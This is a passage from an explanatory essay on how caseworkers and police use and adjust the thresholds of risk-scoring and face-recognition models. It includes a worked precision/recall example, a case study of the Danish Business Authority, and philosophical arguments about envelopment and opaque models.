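# How frontline public officials understand the limits and adjustable thresholds of AI models

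## Scores, thresholds and the officials who use them

Public agencies use statistical models to help decide which cases their staff should look at. The uses include tax audits, fraud detection, child protection and the profiling of job seekers (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, *Bridging the gap*, 2024). The model gives each case a number, called a score, and an official usually decides what to do about the person or company involved.

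Frontline officials, such as caseworkers, call screeners, probation officers and police officers, handle individual cases and act on a model's output. Scholars of public administration call them street-level bureaucrats. They have considerable discretion, because the law gives them a standard and leaves them to apply it. An American child protection team, for example, must judge whether a report shows a child at imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect, often from a few sentences by a teacher or a nurse. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, point out that discretion lets staff fit a decision to circumstances that nobody foresaw, but also lets them treat two similar families differently for no good reason. When an official policy or a model recommends a decision, discretion includes the power to override the recommendation.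 Pokharel (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, models overrides as something that staff use up over time, and finds that they peak on Mondays and early in the fiscal year.

### From data to action

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that uses a model to help screen child welfare referrals. A hotline worker takes a call about a child and enters a referral in the county's case system. A supervisor sends emergencies straight to a caseworker or the police. Most of the rest go to a team of up to four people, who have one hour to review as many as four referrals. The model uses 460 items of data from the case system to calculate the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home within 24 months. The household's history with child welfare contributes most to the prediction. Software converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, a colour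 from green to red and a risk band from very low to very high. The team sees these on a dashboard alongside the new report and any criminal history. It then closes the referral, sends it for an informal assessment or opens a formal investigation.

The model is designed not to use the new report, so a badly injured child from a family with no history can get a low score. It also predicts removal from the home within two years, while the team has to decide whether the child is in danger now.

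Many systems flag a case or show an official a candidate match only if its score is at or above a set threshold. When British police use live facial recognition, for example, cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people. According to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, some police systems use a threshold of 0.6. The software disregards lower scores and alerts nearby officers to higher ones, and the officers decide what to do. For searches of stored photographs, the Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must each assess every potential match by eye.

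Some agencies set no threshold. Douglas County, Colorado, gave its child protection teams a similar 1–20 score and left them to interpret it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings that covered 207 reports, some discussed with the score and some without. The screen also showed the predicted percentage of children with that score who would enter out-of-home care. A team could have picked a percentage and investigated every child above it, but the researchers found no team that did, and the caseworkers talked only about the score.

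Criminal investigators also usually search for faces without a threshold, as the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains. The software returns the most similar faces in the database, even if the right person is not in it, and a human reviewer has to rule out the wrong matches. In its guidance, the US Department of Justice urges police agencies to set a minimum score. Another common practice is to take as many cases from the top of the list as staff have time for. This creates a threshold that moves with the workload, so a household that gets a visit in a quiet month may not get one in a busy month with the same score.

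### What a score of 0.8 means

A threshold of 0.8 looks strict. Whether it is depends on what kind of number the score is.

A score is a calibrated probability if it matches how often the outcome occurs. Probation scores in England and Wales are meant to work this way. The March 2026 version of HM Prison and Probation Service's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020) describes predictors that give the percentage likelihood of proven reoffending within two years. Proven reoffending means a further offence that leads to a sanction, so undetected offences do not count. If such a predictor is well calibrated, roughly 80 of every 100 people with a score of 80% will have a proven reoffence in that time.

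A score between 0 and 1 is not automatically calibrated. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives the example of a model that ranks patients correctly by risk but overestimates everyone's chance of disease. It also cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of how well they ranked cases, but only 36% with a measure of calibration. Modern neural networks are especially prone to poor calibration, which is why *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study that converts police crash reports into probabilities, treats calibration as something to test.

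To test the scores, analysts gather the cases scored around 0.7, wait for the outcomes and count the positives. If the share is far from 70%, they can rescale the scores without retraining the model, though *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) warns that this requires many real cases with confirmed outcomes. An agency may not have them. For example, if it doesn't inspect companies with low scores, it won't learn how many of them were fraudulent.

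A ranking or a risk band shows only where a case stands among other cases. On a percentile scale, 0.8 means that the case scored higher than 80% of them. If 2% of all cases are positive, even a perfect ranking that puts every positive case in the top fifth leaves 90% of that fifth negative. The Douglas County score ranks children this way in twenty steps. Children with the highest score, 20, had a 35% chance of placement outside the home within two years, and those who scored below 9 had a chance of under 5%. A score of 16 out of 20 therefore means a probability of placement far below 80%.

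Face recognition software reduces each face to a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score from how close two lists are. The National Academies warn against reading this score as a probability or a "percentage match", because each developer chooses its own scale. Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 are common, but others run from 0 to 19,000, from 2 to 3 or from 0.6 to 0.9. A score of 0.8 is two-thirds of the way up the 0.6 to 0.9 scale but falls outside the 2 to 3 scale.

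Even on a fixed scale, a similarity score does not give the probability that a match is right, because that also depends on how likely the person the police are looking for is to be in the collection searched. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind Britain's Police National Database on a collection of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person in 99.0% of searches for people who were in the collection, and returned a wrong person in 2.7% of searches for people who were not.

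Suppose police run 1,000 searches at those rates. If half of the people they search for are in the database, about 495 searches find the right person and about 14 return only a stranger. If ten of the people are in the database, about ten searches find the right person and 27 return only a stranger. The share of matches that are correct falls from 97% to 27%, even though the software and threshold are the same.

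The National Physical Laboratory notes that thresholds do not carry over between products. In 2024–25, according to POST, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras gave 2,077 alerts at a threshold of 0.6, of which 2,067 were correct. The database software, set at 0.7, which looks stricter, returned a wrong person in 32.6% of test searches for people who were not in the database. The two systems do different jobs, so these figures do not show which is better. But an officer who relied on experience with the cameras to judge the database's matches would be badly misled.

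### An invented example: 10,000 company registrations

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 10,000 company registrations, 200 of them fraudulent, and a model gives each one a score between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.6, the model flags 100 registrations, 75 of them fraudulent. At 0.2, it flags 400, of which 150 are fraudulent. The Danish Business Authority does similar work, and its caseworkers could move the threshold.

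Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags. Both can be calculated from the counts of flagged cases, truly positive cases, and cases that are both. The same counts give the number of false positives (cases flagged wrongly) and false negatives (positive cases missed).

| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
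| Flagged registrations | 100 | 400 |
| Frauds among them | 75 | 150 |
| False flags | 100 − 75 = 25 | 400 − 150 = 250 |
| Missed frauds | 200 − 75 = 125 | 200 − 150 = 50 |
| Precision | 75 / 100 = 75% | 150 / 400 = 37.5% |
| Recall | 75 / 200 = 37.5% | 150 / 200 = 75% |

Lowering the threshold doubles the number of frauds the agency catches and cuts the number it misses from 125 to 50, but false flags rise tenfold, from 25 to 250. The 300 additional flags catch only 75 more frauds, so three in four of the newly flagged companies are honest, a higher share than among all flagged companies. The model and every company's score stay the same. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fraud and a false flag each do, which the scores don't measure.

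The change affects how likely a flag is to be right, although the flag on the caseworker's screen may look identical. A flagged company is usually a fraud when the threshold is 0.6, but usually not when it is 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.6 is the lowest probability of fraud in the flagged group, so the precision, or share of flags that are right, is higher than 60%, here 75%.

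An overall accuracy figure would not show most of this. At a threshold of 0.6, the model makes 150 mistakes in 10,000 cases and is 98.5% accurate, while at 0.2 it makes 300 and is 97% accurate. A model that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, because 9,800 of the companies are honest.

### What staff can know about a model's limits

Even a caseworker who knows that table by heart cannot tell from it whether the company under review is one of the 75 frauds or one of the 25 honest firms. Error rates describe a group of cases, and knowing them for every threshold in use does not identify which cases in the group are mistakes.

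Staff may also know the conditions in which a model fails. For face recognition, the main one is a bad photograph. The National Academies report that leading algorithms find the right entry among 12 million identities in 99.9% of searches when the pictures are of mugshot quality, but that accuracy drops sharply when they are worse. Models that use administrative records have less visible weak spots. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe models that lost accuracy because an agency trained them in one region and used them in another, the labour market changed, or fraudsters adapted. The warning about regions would apply to Douglas County, where developers trained the model on Denver-area records that left out the county.

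With this sort of knowledge, staff can recognize when to distrust the published error rates, but they still can't tell whether a particular result is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts how police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a match from a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. Anyone who knew how face recognition fails would have given that match little weight. Yet a poor photograph does not prove a match wrong. In one test that the National Academies describe, two algorithms working from a heavily blurred picture still placed the right person among the top 50 of 12 million. The police had no corroborating evidence when they arrested Gatlin.

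The same gap exists where the data are good and the outcome is rare. In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) built models from records on 274,811 people. Of these, 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women went on to commit serious violence. They state that statistical methods can show that some offenders pose a higher risk than others but cannot predict such an offence with high certainty. HM Prison and Probation Service tells its staff that the predictors cannot identify how risk factors affect an individual, and asks them to add their own professional judgment.

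The caseworker therefore needs evidence other than the score to find out whether this company is a fraud, and could get it by calling the accountant or visiting the registered address. Knowing the model's limits can help officials decide what to check. For example, a child protection worker who knows that the score leaves out the new report has a reason to read that report closely.

### Opaque and readable models

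An analyst with enough cases and outcomes can count a model's errors without knowing how it arrives at its scores. Whether looking inside the model would also help depends on the type of model. A readable model, which researchers call interpretable, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. An opaque model is one that people cannot follow even with full access to it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between glass-box and black-box systems. Its example of a glass box is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child welfare model in Pennsylvania that uses logistic regression. The tool adds up weighted facts about a family, and an auditor can inspect the weights. Face recognition is opaque because a deep neural network passes an image through many layers of calculation whose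 results become steadily harder for a person to interpret.

The line between readable and opaque models is not sharp, and Rystrøm and colleagues concede that a regression with thousands of variables can exceed what anyone can hold in mind. Secrecy is a separate problem. If a vendor refuses to show a simple model, disclosure would solve the problem, but disclosing an opaque model does not make it understandable. Even when a model is of a readable type, its users may not have read it. The Douglas County score comes from a regression, yet some caseworkers there did not know which records it used.

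Agencies accept opaque models largely because these models perform better on images and other unstructured data. Staff can still learn how often such a model errs at each threshold and which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong, and they or their managers can adjust the threshold. The dispute is over whether this knowledge and control make it acceptable to use a model whose workings nobody can follow.

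## Caseworkers who could move the threshold at the Danish Business Authority

At the Danish Business Authority, caseworkers could move a fraud model's threshold. They could also switch a model off, send it back for retraining and overrule its results. The agency keeps Denmark's business register, which lists about 809,000 companies. Each year, its staff check new registrations and about 292,000 annual statements for mistakes and fraud.

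Six researchers wrote two papers together about the agency. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) is for managers, and *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) is for other researchers. They wanted to know how an organisation that has to explain its decisions could safely use models that nobody can explain.

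The agency set up a Machine Learning Lab in 2017 because the number of documents it had to process was growing fast. Most projects begin with a caseworker's suggestion. The lab builds a prototype with caseworkers' help, a steering committee decides whether to adopt it, and outside consultants install and maintain it. Caseworkers remain responsible for evaluating the model and having it retrained.

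The researchers held 21 interviews with 14 people, all given pseudonyms, between August 2018 and October 2020. Nine made up the lab's entire staff. Only two, Daniel and William, were caseworkers at the agency, and both worked on company registrations. David and John were caseworkers for Early Warning Europe, a network that helps companies in distress and used one of the lab's models. Mary was a chief consultant on annual statements. One of the researchers, Per Rådberg Nagbøl, had kept field diaries since September 2017, first as a consultant to the agency and then as a doctoral student funded equally by the agency and the IT University of Copenhagen. The team also read project documents and checked the code repository to see which model each project used.

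The study covered eight projects. Three looked for fraud or violations, one each in new registrations, the asset values that auditors reported, and companies' accounting policies for property. The others detected missing signatures, read identity documents, checked industry codes, predicted bankruptcies and recommended content on the agency's website. The signature and registration projects differ most in what a caseworker can do with the result.

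### A signature that staff can check by eye

A company's founding document must be signed. If it isn't, a caseworker rejects it and the company gets no business number. The Signature model takes an image of the document and returns separate probabilities that it has a physical signature, a digital signature, or no signature. The model is a deep neural network and therefore opaque.

The lab accepted this because a caseworker can look at the document. One caseworker saw no need to know why the model had given its answer, "because I can see instantly if it's right or not right". Steven, a data scientist, imagined a founder phoning to ask about a rejection. The caseworker could reply that the document has no signature, and wouldn't have to cite "a variable 644 in the corner".

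This check works only if a caseworker looks at the document. According to the 2020 article by Asatiani and colleagues, caseworkers check documents that the model classifies as incomplete or classifies with low confidence. Documents that it accepts go on to the next stage of processing. A caseworker would therefore soon notice if the model had marked a signed document as unsigned, but an unsigned document that the model accepted with high confidence could get further before anyone noticed. In 2021 the researchers wrote that a caseworker always verifies the decisions of models that affect customers, but they did not explain how this works for documents that the model accepts.

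A tester from outside the agency found another weakness when the model classified a picture of a wooden toy animal as a signed document. The lab had trained the network only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, and its answers to anything else were unpredictable. The agency then added a filter that removes images that aren't documents before they reach the model, though this doesn't prevent mistakes on real documents. Asatiani and colleagues treat the filter as an example of envelopment, a concept from robotics that philosophers have extended to AI. Envelopment means restricting a model's task, inputs, training data and outputs so that it stays predictable even if it is opaque.

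The lab found a weakness in its identity-document software in a similar way. The software did very badly on the photographs people sent in, partly because it was sensitive to the angle of the image. Results improved once the lab rotated the images before running the software. In both cases, people discovered a limit by trying the model on awkward inputs, without an explanation of how it worked.

### A fraud score that staff cannot check at a glance

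The Company Registration model uses data from the business register, annual statements and value-added tax reports to estimate the probability that a new company is a vehicle for fraud. A caseworker who opens a flagged registration cannot see straight away whether the founders intend to run the business they have declared. Mark, a data scientist, said that the harder it is for a caseworker to see the right answer, the more important it is for the algorithm's output to come with an explanation.

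The lab compared several models for this task, and gradient boosting performed best. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. James, who led the lab's team, said they could have chosen a deep neural network but had found it too complex to explain.

In their 2020 article, the researchers presented gradient boosting as the explainable choice for the fraud score, but in their 2021 article they wrote that boosting improves a decision tree's performance and makes its behaviour far more difficult to explain. Mark's account suggests how both statements could be true. The lab wanted algorithms that fairly easily give a sense of which factors matter most. A list of important factors gives caseworkers a general idea of what drives the scores, but it doesn't let them trace one company's score through all the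 trees. The fraud model is opaque in that sense, though staff could learn more about it than about the signature network. The researchers do not describe the caseworkers' screen, so it is unclear whether the factors appeared next to the score.

People at the agency also differed over how much opacity to accept. Mary said it was very important to her that a system was "not a black box". Steven said if explainable models performed very badly and an opaque one did better, the lab would use the opaque one and work out afterwards how to explain it. Jason, another team leader in the lab, said the lab used neural networks only where the impact was low or where people could objectively establish that an output was false. The signature model easily meets that test, but a fraud score doesn't, because a wrong flag can put an honest company under suspicion and may take an investigation to disprove.

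### What caseworkers could do with a model

Susan, a data scientist, said that for some models there would be "some guidance threshold set by us", which caseworkers were then free to move up and down. The 2021 article also includes what seems to be a longer version of the same remark, in which the speaker mentions a guidance threshold, says "Actually, no", and settles on "some guidance". The data scientists may therefore have given caseworkers advice about where to set that model's threshold rather than a fixed number to start from.

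Staff also had to choose what kind of performance they wanted. Mark said the lab could aim for precision. Another measure, apparently recall, might be worth using if caseworkers had enough time, although it would probably give them more work. The lab discussed with caseworkers which measure mattered most in each case.

Caseworkers also had a say in what a flag would do. One interviewee described the lab asking whether a marker should stop a case or let it through for someone to look up later. This choice can matter as much as the threshold, because a mistaken flag delays an honest founder if it stops the registration but may not affect the founder at all if it lets the case through.

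Caseworkers could move the threshold once the model was in use. The 2020 article describes this specifically for Company Registration, where staff adjusted the threshold to get the most useful and precise recommendations. They faced a trade-off between false flags and missed frauds, as in the invented example of 10,000 registrations. Neither article gives any threshold values or reports how often staff changed them. It is also unclear whether each caseworker had a separate setting or the team shared one. If the settings were separate, a company's chance of being investigated could depend on which caseworker received its file.

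Caseworkers could switch off a model's output, or mute it, if the results were too poor for any threshold to help. James described one occasion when they muted a model because they could not use its output for anything. The lab then took the model down and retrained it.

Staff can decide that a model is wasting their time without knowing how it works. But a model that produces many false flags may still be useful. At the lower threshold in the invented example, more than six in ten flags are wrong, yet the model finds three-quarters of the frauds. A team that judged the model only by the flags it opened might mute it and miss those frauds.

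Retraining changes the scores themselves. The lab chose to train each model on a fixed set of data rather than let it keep learning from new cases, so, as Jason put it, the model "will not become smart until we retrain it". This makes the model's behaviour easier to test, but people have to notice when a model is out of date. Data scientists therefore talk regularly with caseworkers about how the models are performing and what new kinds of data are coming in.

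The agency labelled a large body of training data by hand for both Signature and Company Registration, with advice from subject specialists. Steven described a set of about 6,000 labelled documents. The lab kept some of them out of training as a test set and asked specialists whether the test documents were representative of what the agency receives.

Daniel explained why a fraud model goes out of date. Years earlier, many bakeries had committed fraud, and some control departments still wanted the machine to find cases exactly like the ones they already knew. But it no longer made sense to look for bakeries, because those businesses were now selling flowers or making computers. Daniel's own team wanted a model that would point to areas nobody had thought of.

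Moving the threshold wouldn't solve this problem. A model that has learned to associate fraud with bakeries will give a fraudulent flower shop a low score, and lowering the threshold enough to catch the shop would also flag many honest companies. The model needs new examples, and caseworkers often have them.

Finally, a caseworker could overrule the model. Jason said that when the agency forcibly dissolves a company, it may have to document the decision in court. He thought the law required it to present only the human decision, but the agency also wanted to be able to explain the model's part in it. A caseworker can overrule the signature model just by looking at the page, but needs other evidence about the company to overrule a fraud score with good reason. The researchers do not report how often anyone did so.

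### How staff said they came to understand the models

William, who did not claim to be a technical person, learned most by helping to train the model. He said that training it and seeing what came out "made my understanding of it a lot better". A caseworker who helps with training can compare the examples that went in with the results, and ask the data scientists about any surprises. This is a form of social explanation, in which people build a shared understanding by asking questions and working together.

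The researchers did not test what William had learned. Someone can see how new examples change a model's results and still not know what share of its flags are wrong at the current threshold. Daniel's story about the bakeries is better evidence of understanding because it describes a real limit, which is that a model trained on old frauds may miss new ones. A caseworker who knows this has a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a company is honest.

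Experts could fail when they explained a model directly to caseworkers. David said that a data scientist explaining a model to the caseworkers at Early Warning Europe was like a teacher explaining "brain surgery to a group of five-year-olds". Asatiani and colleagues conclude that a short and partly incomplete explanation may be more useful to a non-expert than a precise technical one. David also said that the partner organisations supplied training and documentation with the model so that users would "at least" know "the logic of using it". Knowing this logic is a more modest aim than understanding how the model calculates its results, and is closer to what a caseworker needs when deciding how to treat a score.

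The data scientists had mixed views of their own success. Steven said they could often explain an opaque model well enough for caseworkers to understand and use it. Mark said the difficult part had been talking with caseworkers, "who see the world in a different way". Steven and David may have had different models in mind, so their accounts don't necessarily conflict. Even so, David's experience is a reason to ask the people who receive an explanation whether it worked, but the researchers interviewed only two of the agency's own caseworkers.

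Asatiani and colleagues also write that the agency clearly explained the models' boundaries to its staff. In the interview extract they print with this claim, Mary describes around 160 rules for checking annual statements. Some stop a company from filing until it corrects an error, and others warn it of a likely mistake but let it continue. Because these are explicit rules that companies encounter when they file, the extract is little evidence of what caseworkers understood about a model that had learned from data.

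### Acceptance without a measure of decision quality

Jason, who led a team in the lab that built the models, called the ability to mute a model or change its threshold "a major cultural factor" in the agency's adoption of machine learning, and was surprised by the idea of such a "control tower". Susan, who described the guidance thresholds, also worked in the lab. No caseworker quoted in either article describes moving a threshold or says that this ability made a model more acceptable.

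Jason may well be right, since the lab worked closely with caseworkers and would probably have noticed if they had refused to use its models. But caseworkers could welcome the control without understanding what it does. Someone who raises the threshold sees fewer flagged cases, and a larger share of those flags turn out to be correct, but they don't see the frauds that the model no longer flags. The change could feel like an improvement even if it let through more fraud than the agency would want.

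Neither article measures the quality of decisions or reports error rates for any model, counts of frauds caught or missed, or comparisons of results before and after a threshold change. The 2020 article states that the efficiency gains from the signature model outweighed the cost of human checks, and that choosing more explainable models had usually reduced performance only slightly, but it gives no figures for either claim. In 2021 the researchers took the agency's success in putting several models into use as a sign that envelopment works, although a model can stay in use without improving decisions.

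The researchers acknowledge some of these limits. They could not examine long-term effects, and their interviews were limited to what people chose to tell them. They also picked the agency because it had strong technical skills and a commitment to explainable systems, and a senior manager who worked on machine learning helped to arrange the early interviews. An agency with fewer data scientists, or one that bought its models from a vendor, might find it much harder to retrain a model whenever caseworkers complained. The diaries and code repository are good evidence of which models the agency built and how staff worked with them, but they do not show whether staff set the thresholds well.

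### X-RAI and the later evaluations

The agency was meanwhile developing a procedure that could produce some of the missing evidence. *X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) describes four sets of questions for managing a model. Staff complete two before the model goes into use. The first covers its purpose, data and explainability, and the second is an evaluation plan that includes how well the model must perform and when to mute or retrain it. Once the model is running, a third set guides regular evaluation meetings and a fourth starts the retraining process. The agency made these mandatory for all models from the lab.

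To evaluate a model, a caseworker who would normally do the task by hand judges its classifications. At the meeting, staff record the current threshold, its history, whether it should change and why. They then decide whether to keep the model, retrain it or shut it down. A caseworker who wants to move the threshold therefore has to give colleagues a reason, and staff can review the results at the next meeting.

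Nagbøl and Müller tried at least one of the four sets on each of nine models, but used the evaluation questions on only three. They report no evaluation results and leave the analysis of those data to future work. The method also suits some models better than others. A caseworker's judgment is a good standard for checking a model that looks for signatures, but caseworkers can be wrong about fraud. If they review only flagged companies, they will also miss the frauds that scored below the threshold.

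In *Designing a Risk Assessment Tool for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher describe rebuilding the first set of questions between April 2019 and March 2021, by which time the agency had deployed 22 AI systems. In their tool, the staff who will use a model describe in words the consequences of each kind of right and wrong result, and data scientists supply the number of each. In the invented example, data scientists would report 250 false flags at the lower threshold, and caseworkers would describe what a false flag does to an honest company. The tool also includes a question about whether a person can instantly verify the output.

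The trials showed why caseworkers and data scientists both had to take part. Data scientists struggled with questions about the agency's objectives and about how explainable a model needed to be. One said that defining the need for transparency was the business unit's job. The researchers gave up on calculating an automatic risk score, as a Canadian government tool does, because the answers depended too much on context and on one another. Instead, caseworkers and data scientists meet with a facilitator and answer a final list of questions, including whether the model is interpretable enough. The agency cannot use the model until every answer is yes. Nagbøl and colleagues tried the tool on a fraud model, among others, and found that experts could be hard to involve because they might see the assessment as a formality.

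The collaboration continued for six years, and *X-RAI* (Nagbøl, Krancher and Müller, 2024) extended the framework to a system's whole life. The IT University of Copenhagen lists the agency as a partner in the follow-up project, with a contribution of 956,657 kroner. Nagbøl co-wrote all the studies of the agency described above, so none is an outside check on its work.

In the most recent paper, *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems*, Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller (2025) discuss what happens after a model goes into use. They warn that a system that works well at first may become less accurate or more biased as the world around it changes. Caseworkers could therefore leave a carefully chosen threshold unchanged and still find, a year later, that fewer of the flagged companies were fraudulent.

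## The case for opaque models used within known limits

The Danish agency accepted a neural network that nobody could explain, because staff knew what it was for, controlled its inputs and could check its outputs. Several philosophers have defended this kind of arrangement in general. Most of their examples come from robotics and medicine, so their arguments need testing against the work of caseworkers and police officers.

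### From factory robots to fraud scores

An industrial robot's envelope is the space its arm can reach. Asatiani and colleagues explain that factories mark this space on the floor and keep people out of it so that the robot never meets a situation it cannot handle. The philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the idea more widely. A dishwasher, for example, succeeds because it works inside a closed box built around its limited abilities, while a humanoid robot at the kitchen sink would have to handle whatever it found there.

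Floridi was describing what makes machines work. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turned the idea into a test of when people should accept them. On this view, nobody needs to know how a machine reaches its results as long as people know five other things about it and restrict its use accordingly:

- Training data: the examples the machine learned from. Software that learned to recognise skin cancer mostly from pictures of fair skin does badly on darker skin, and a clinic that knows this can test it first or limit its use.
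- Inputs: what the machine receives, such as a picture of a mole, and how it combines information from different sources.
- Function: the job it is there to do, defined precisely enough for people to test whether it succeeds.
- Outputs: everything it can produce, such as "malignant" or "not malignant".
- Boundaries: the situations in which it will operate.

Robbins's most detailed example is software that listens to emergency calls and classifies each one as a possible cardiac arrest or not. A false alarm may send an ambulance unnecessarily. If the software misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins argues, the patient is no worse off than without it. People can weigh these risks without knowing how the software analyses a voice. By contrast, Robbins would reject a robot that examined arriving hospital patients and decided who should wait, because nobody could list the situations it might face or the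 ways it might harm people.

The claim about a mistaken "no" from the software holds only if the call handler listens just as carefully after it answers. A handler who relaxes could miss a cardiac arrest that they would have recognised without the software.

Decisions about loans, prison sentences and the American No-Fly list seem to require reasons, so Robbins would rather bar opaque models from making them than try to make the models explain themselves. Yet Robbins also lists fraud detection among the uses that people have already enveloped. These positions are hard to reconcile if a fraud flag blocks a company's registration, because the founder is then harmed much as a refused borrower is. They are compatible if the flag only sends the file to a caseworker, who must find a reason before acting.

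### Reliability as a reason to believe a result

A fully enveloped machine can still be bad at its job, as Robbins accepts, so people need another reason to trust it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing a system's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could therefore believe the chemotherapy dose that an opaque system recommends, given good evidence that the system is reliable.

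Durán and Jongsma describe four sources of such evidence. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model, review the record of earlier successes and failures, and ask experts to judge the system. Durán and Jongsma doubt that looking inside the model would be an adequate substitute, because a tool that claims to show how an opaque model works is itself software that people need a reason to trust.

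Bjerring and Busch make a stronger claim in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that if AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. A prima facie duty holds unless something else outweighs it. Applied to a public agency, this would mean that a caseworker who overrules a more accurate model on a hunch will make more wrong decisions, and that the public will be harmed by them.

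The invented example of 10,000 company registrations, 200 of them fraudulent, shows how large the benefit could be. Staff who opened 100 files at random would expect to find two frauds, while the 100 files the model flags at a threshold of 0.6 contain 75. An agency that rejected the model because nobody could trace its calculations would have to justify letting 73 more frauds through.

### The argument in four premises

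Together with a further argument about how much explanation people get from human officials, these ideas make a case for opaque models that has four premises:

1. Officials may believe a result without knowing how a person or machine reached it, if they have good evidence that such results are usually right.
2. An agency can get this evidence for an opaque model by restricting the model's use and testing it under those restrictions.
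3. When the model is wrong, staff can discover the mistake in time or the agency can keep the harm small.
4. The agency can give people all the justification it owes them without explaining the model's inner workings.

If all four are true, an agency may use an opaque model.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Doctors used aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked, and they rely on MRI scanners that few of them could explain. But the premise is about what to believe, and Durán and Jongsma stress that a justified belief does not settle what to do. They describe doctors responding to a reliable warning that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the warning and are trying to keep the baby safe. Similarly, a job centre may be right to believe that someone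 has a 40% chance of long-term unemployment and still have to decide whether that justifies a compulsory course.

Premise 2 holds only for the place and period in which the agency tested the model. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to their article, describes a hypothetical model that correctly learns to predict severe cancers in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may start to overestimate the danger to residents. The reply also points out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, because they say that their theory does not require transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability.

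Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would reveal overtreatment, because surgery on a tumour that would never have caused trouble looks like a success. Public agencies face the same difficulty. Suppose a model flags a job seeker as likely to stay unemployed, the agency provides a course, and the person finds work within a month. The course may have helped, or the prediction may have been wrong from the start. To find out how often each happens, the agency would have to withhold the course from a random selection of flagged people.

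### Outputs that staff can check and outputs they cannot

Premise 3 causes the most trouble for frontline work, because staff can check some outputs before they act and cannot check others.

| Output | What staff can examine when they decide | When they learn whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| This document has no signature | The document | At once |
| This face matches one on a watchlist | Both pictures and the person's identity papers | When they establish who the person is |
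| This new company is a vehicle for fraud | Its address, founders and accounts | After an investigation, if anyone opens one |
| This person will still be unemployed in a year | Work history and local vacancies | After a year, unless help changes the outcome |
| This child will suffer serious harm | The new report, the home and the family's history | Perhaps never, if the authorities step in |

The opaque model is easiest to defend in the first row, where a caseworker who looks at the page doesn't need to trust the model. The Danish agency is an example.

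For the outputs lower down the table, staff can gather evidence about the present, but the output is about something hidden or something that has not happened yet. Even with a readable model, nobody can tell by looking at a family whether someone will be injured next year. But staff could notice that the model had counted an old allegation twice or given weight to something irrelevant. If they can check neither the output nor how the model reached it, they have no way to catch a mistake in the case in front of them. Opacity therefore matters most for predictions, which are also the outputs that agencies most want from models.

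A good error rate does not fill this gap, because it doesn't show which flags are wrong. Under Durán and Jongsma's theory, a caseworker in the invented example has the same reason to suspect the 25 honest companies as the 75 frauds flagged with them.

Defenders of opaque models can offer three replies. One is that the agency could investigate a random sample of companies, including some that the model did not flag, to learn how often the model is wrong. This is worth doing but expensive when the outcome is rare. At the 0.6 threshold, there are 125 frauds among 9,900 unflagged companies. A random sample of 300 unflagged companies would contain about four frauds on average, but chance alone could easily produce one or eight, so the agency's estimate of the frauds it had missed could fall anywhere from 33 to 264. Even with a much larger sample, the agency would learn only how many mistakes there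 were and could not identify the ones outside the sample.

Another reply is to send uncertain cases to people, as Steven, one of the Danish data scientists, described doing when it was harder to tell whether the model was right. Suppose the invented agency refuses every registration that scores 0.6 or more, accepts everything below 0.2 and gives the 300 cases in between to caseworkers. Even if the caseworkers judge all 300 perfectly, the agency still refuses 25 honest companies and registers 50 fraudulent ones, because the scores of these 75 companies fall outside the range that caseworkers review.

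The best reply is to limit what a flag can trigger. If a score of 0.6 leads to a phone call and a look at the accounts, the 25 honest founders lose an afternoon but keep their companies. The agency still cannot tell in advance which flags are wrong, but it finds out before doing serious harm. Asatiani and colleagues describe the caseworker as the final boundary of the envelope in this sense. The protection depends on the quality of the review, and a caseworker who has five minutes and no information beyond the score offers little protection. Limiting the flag also does nothing for cases that the model misses, such as a child whose referral a team closes because of a low score.

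### Whether machines face a double standard

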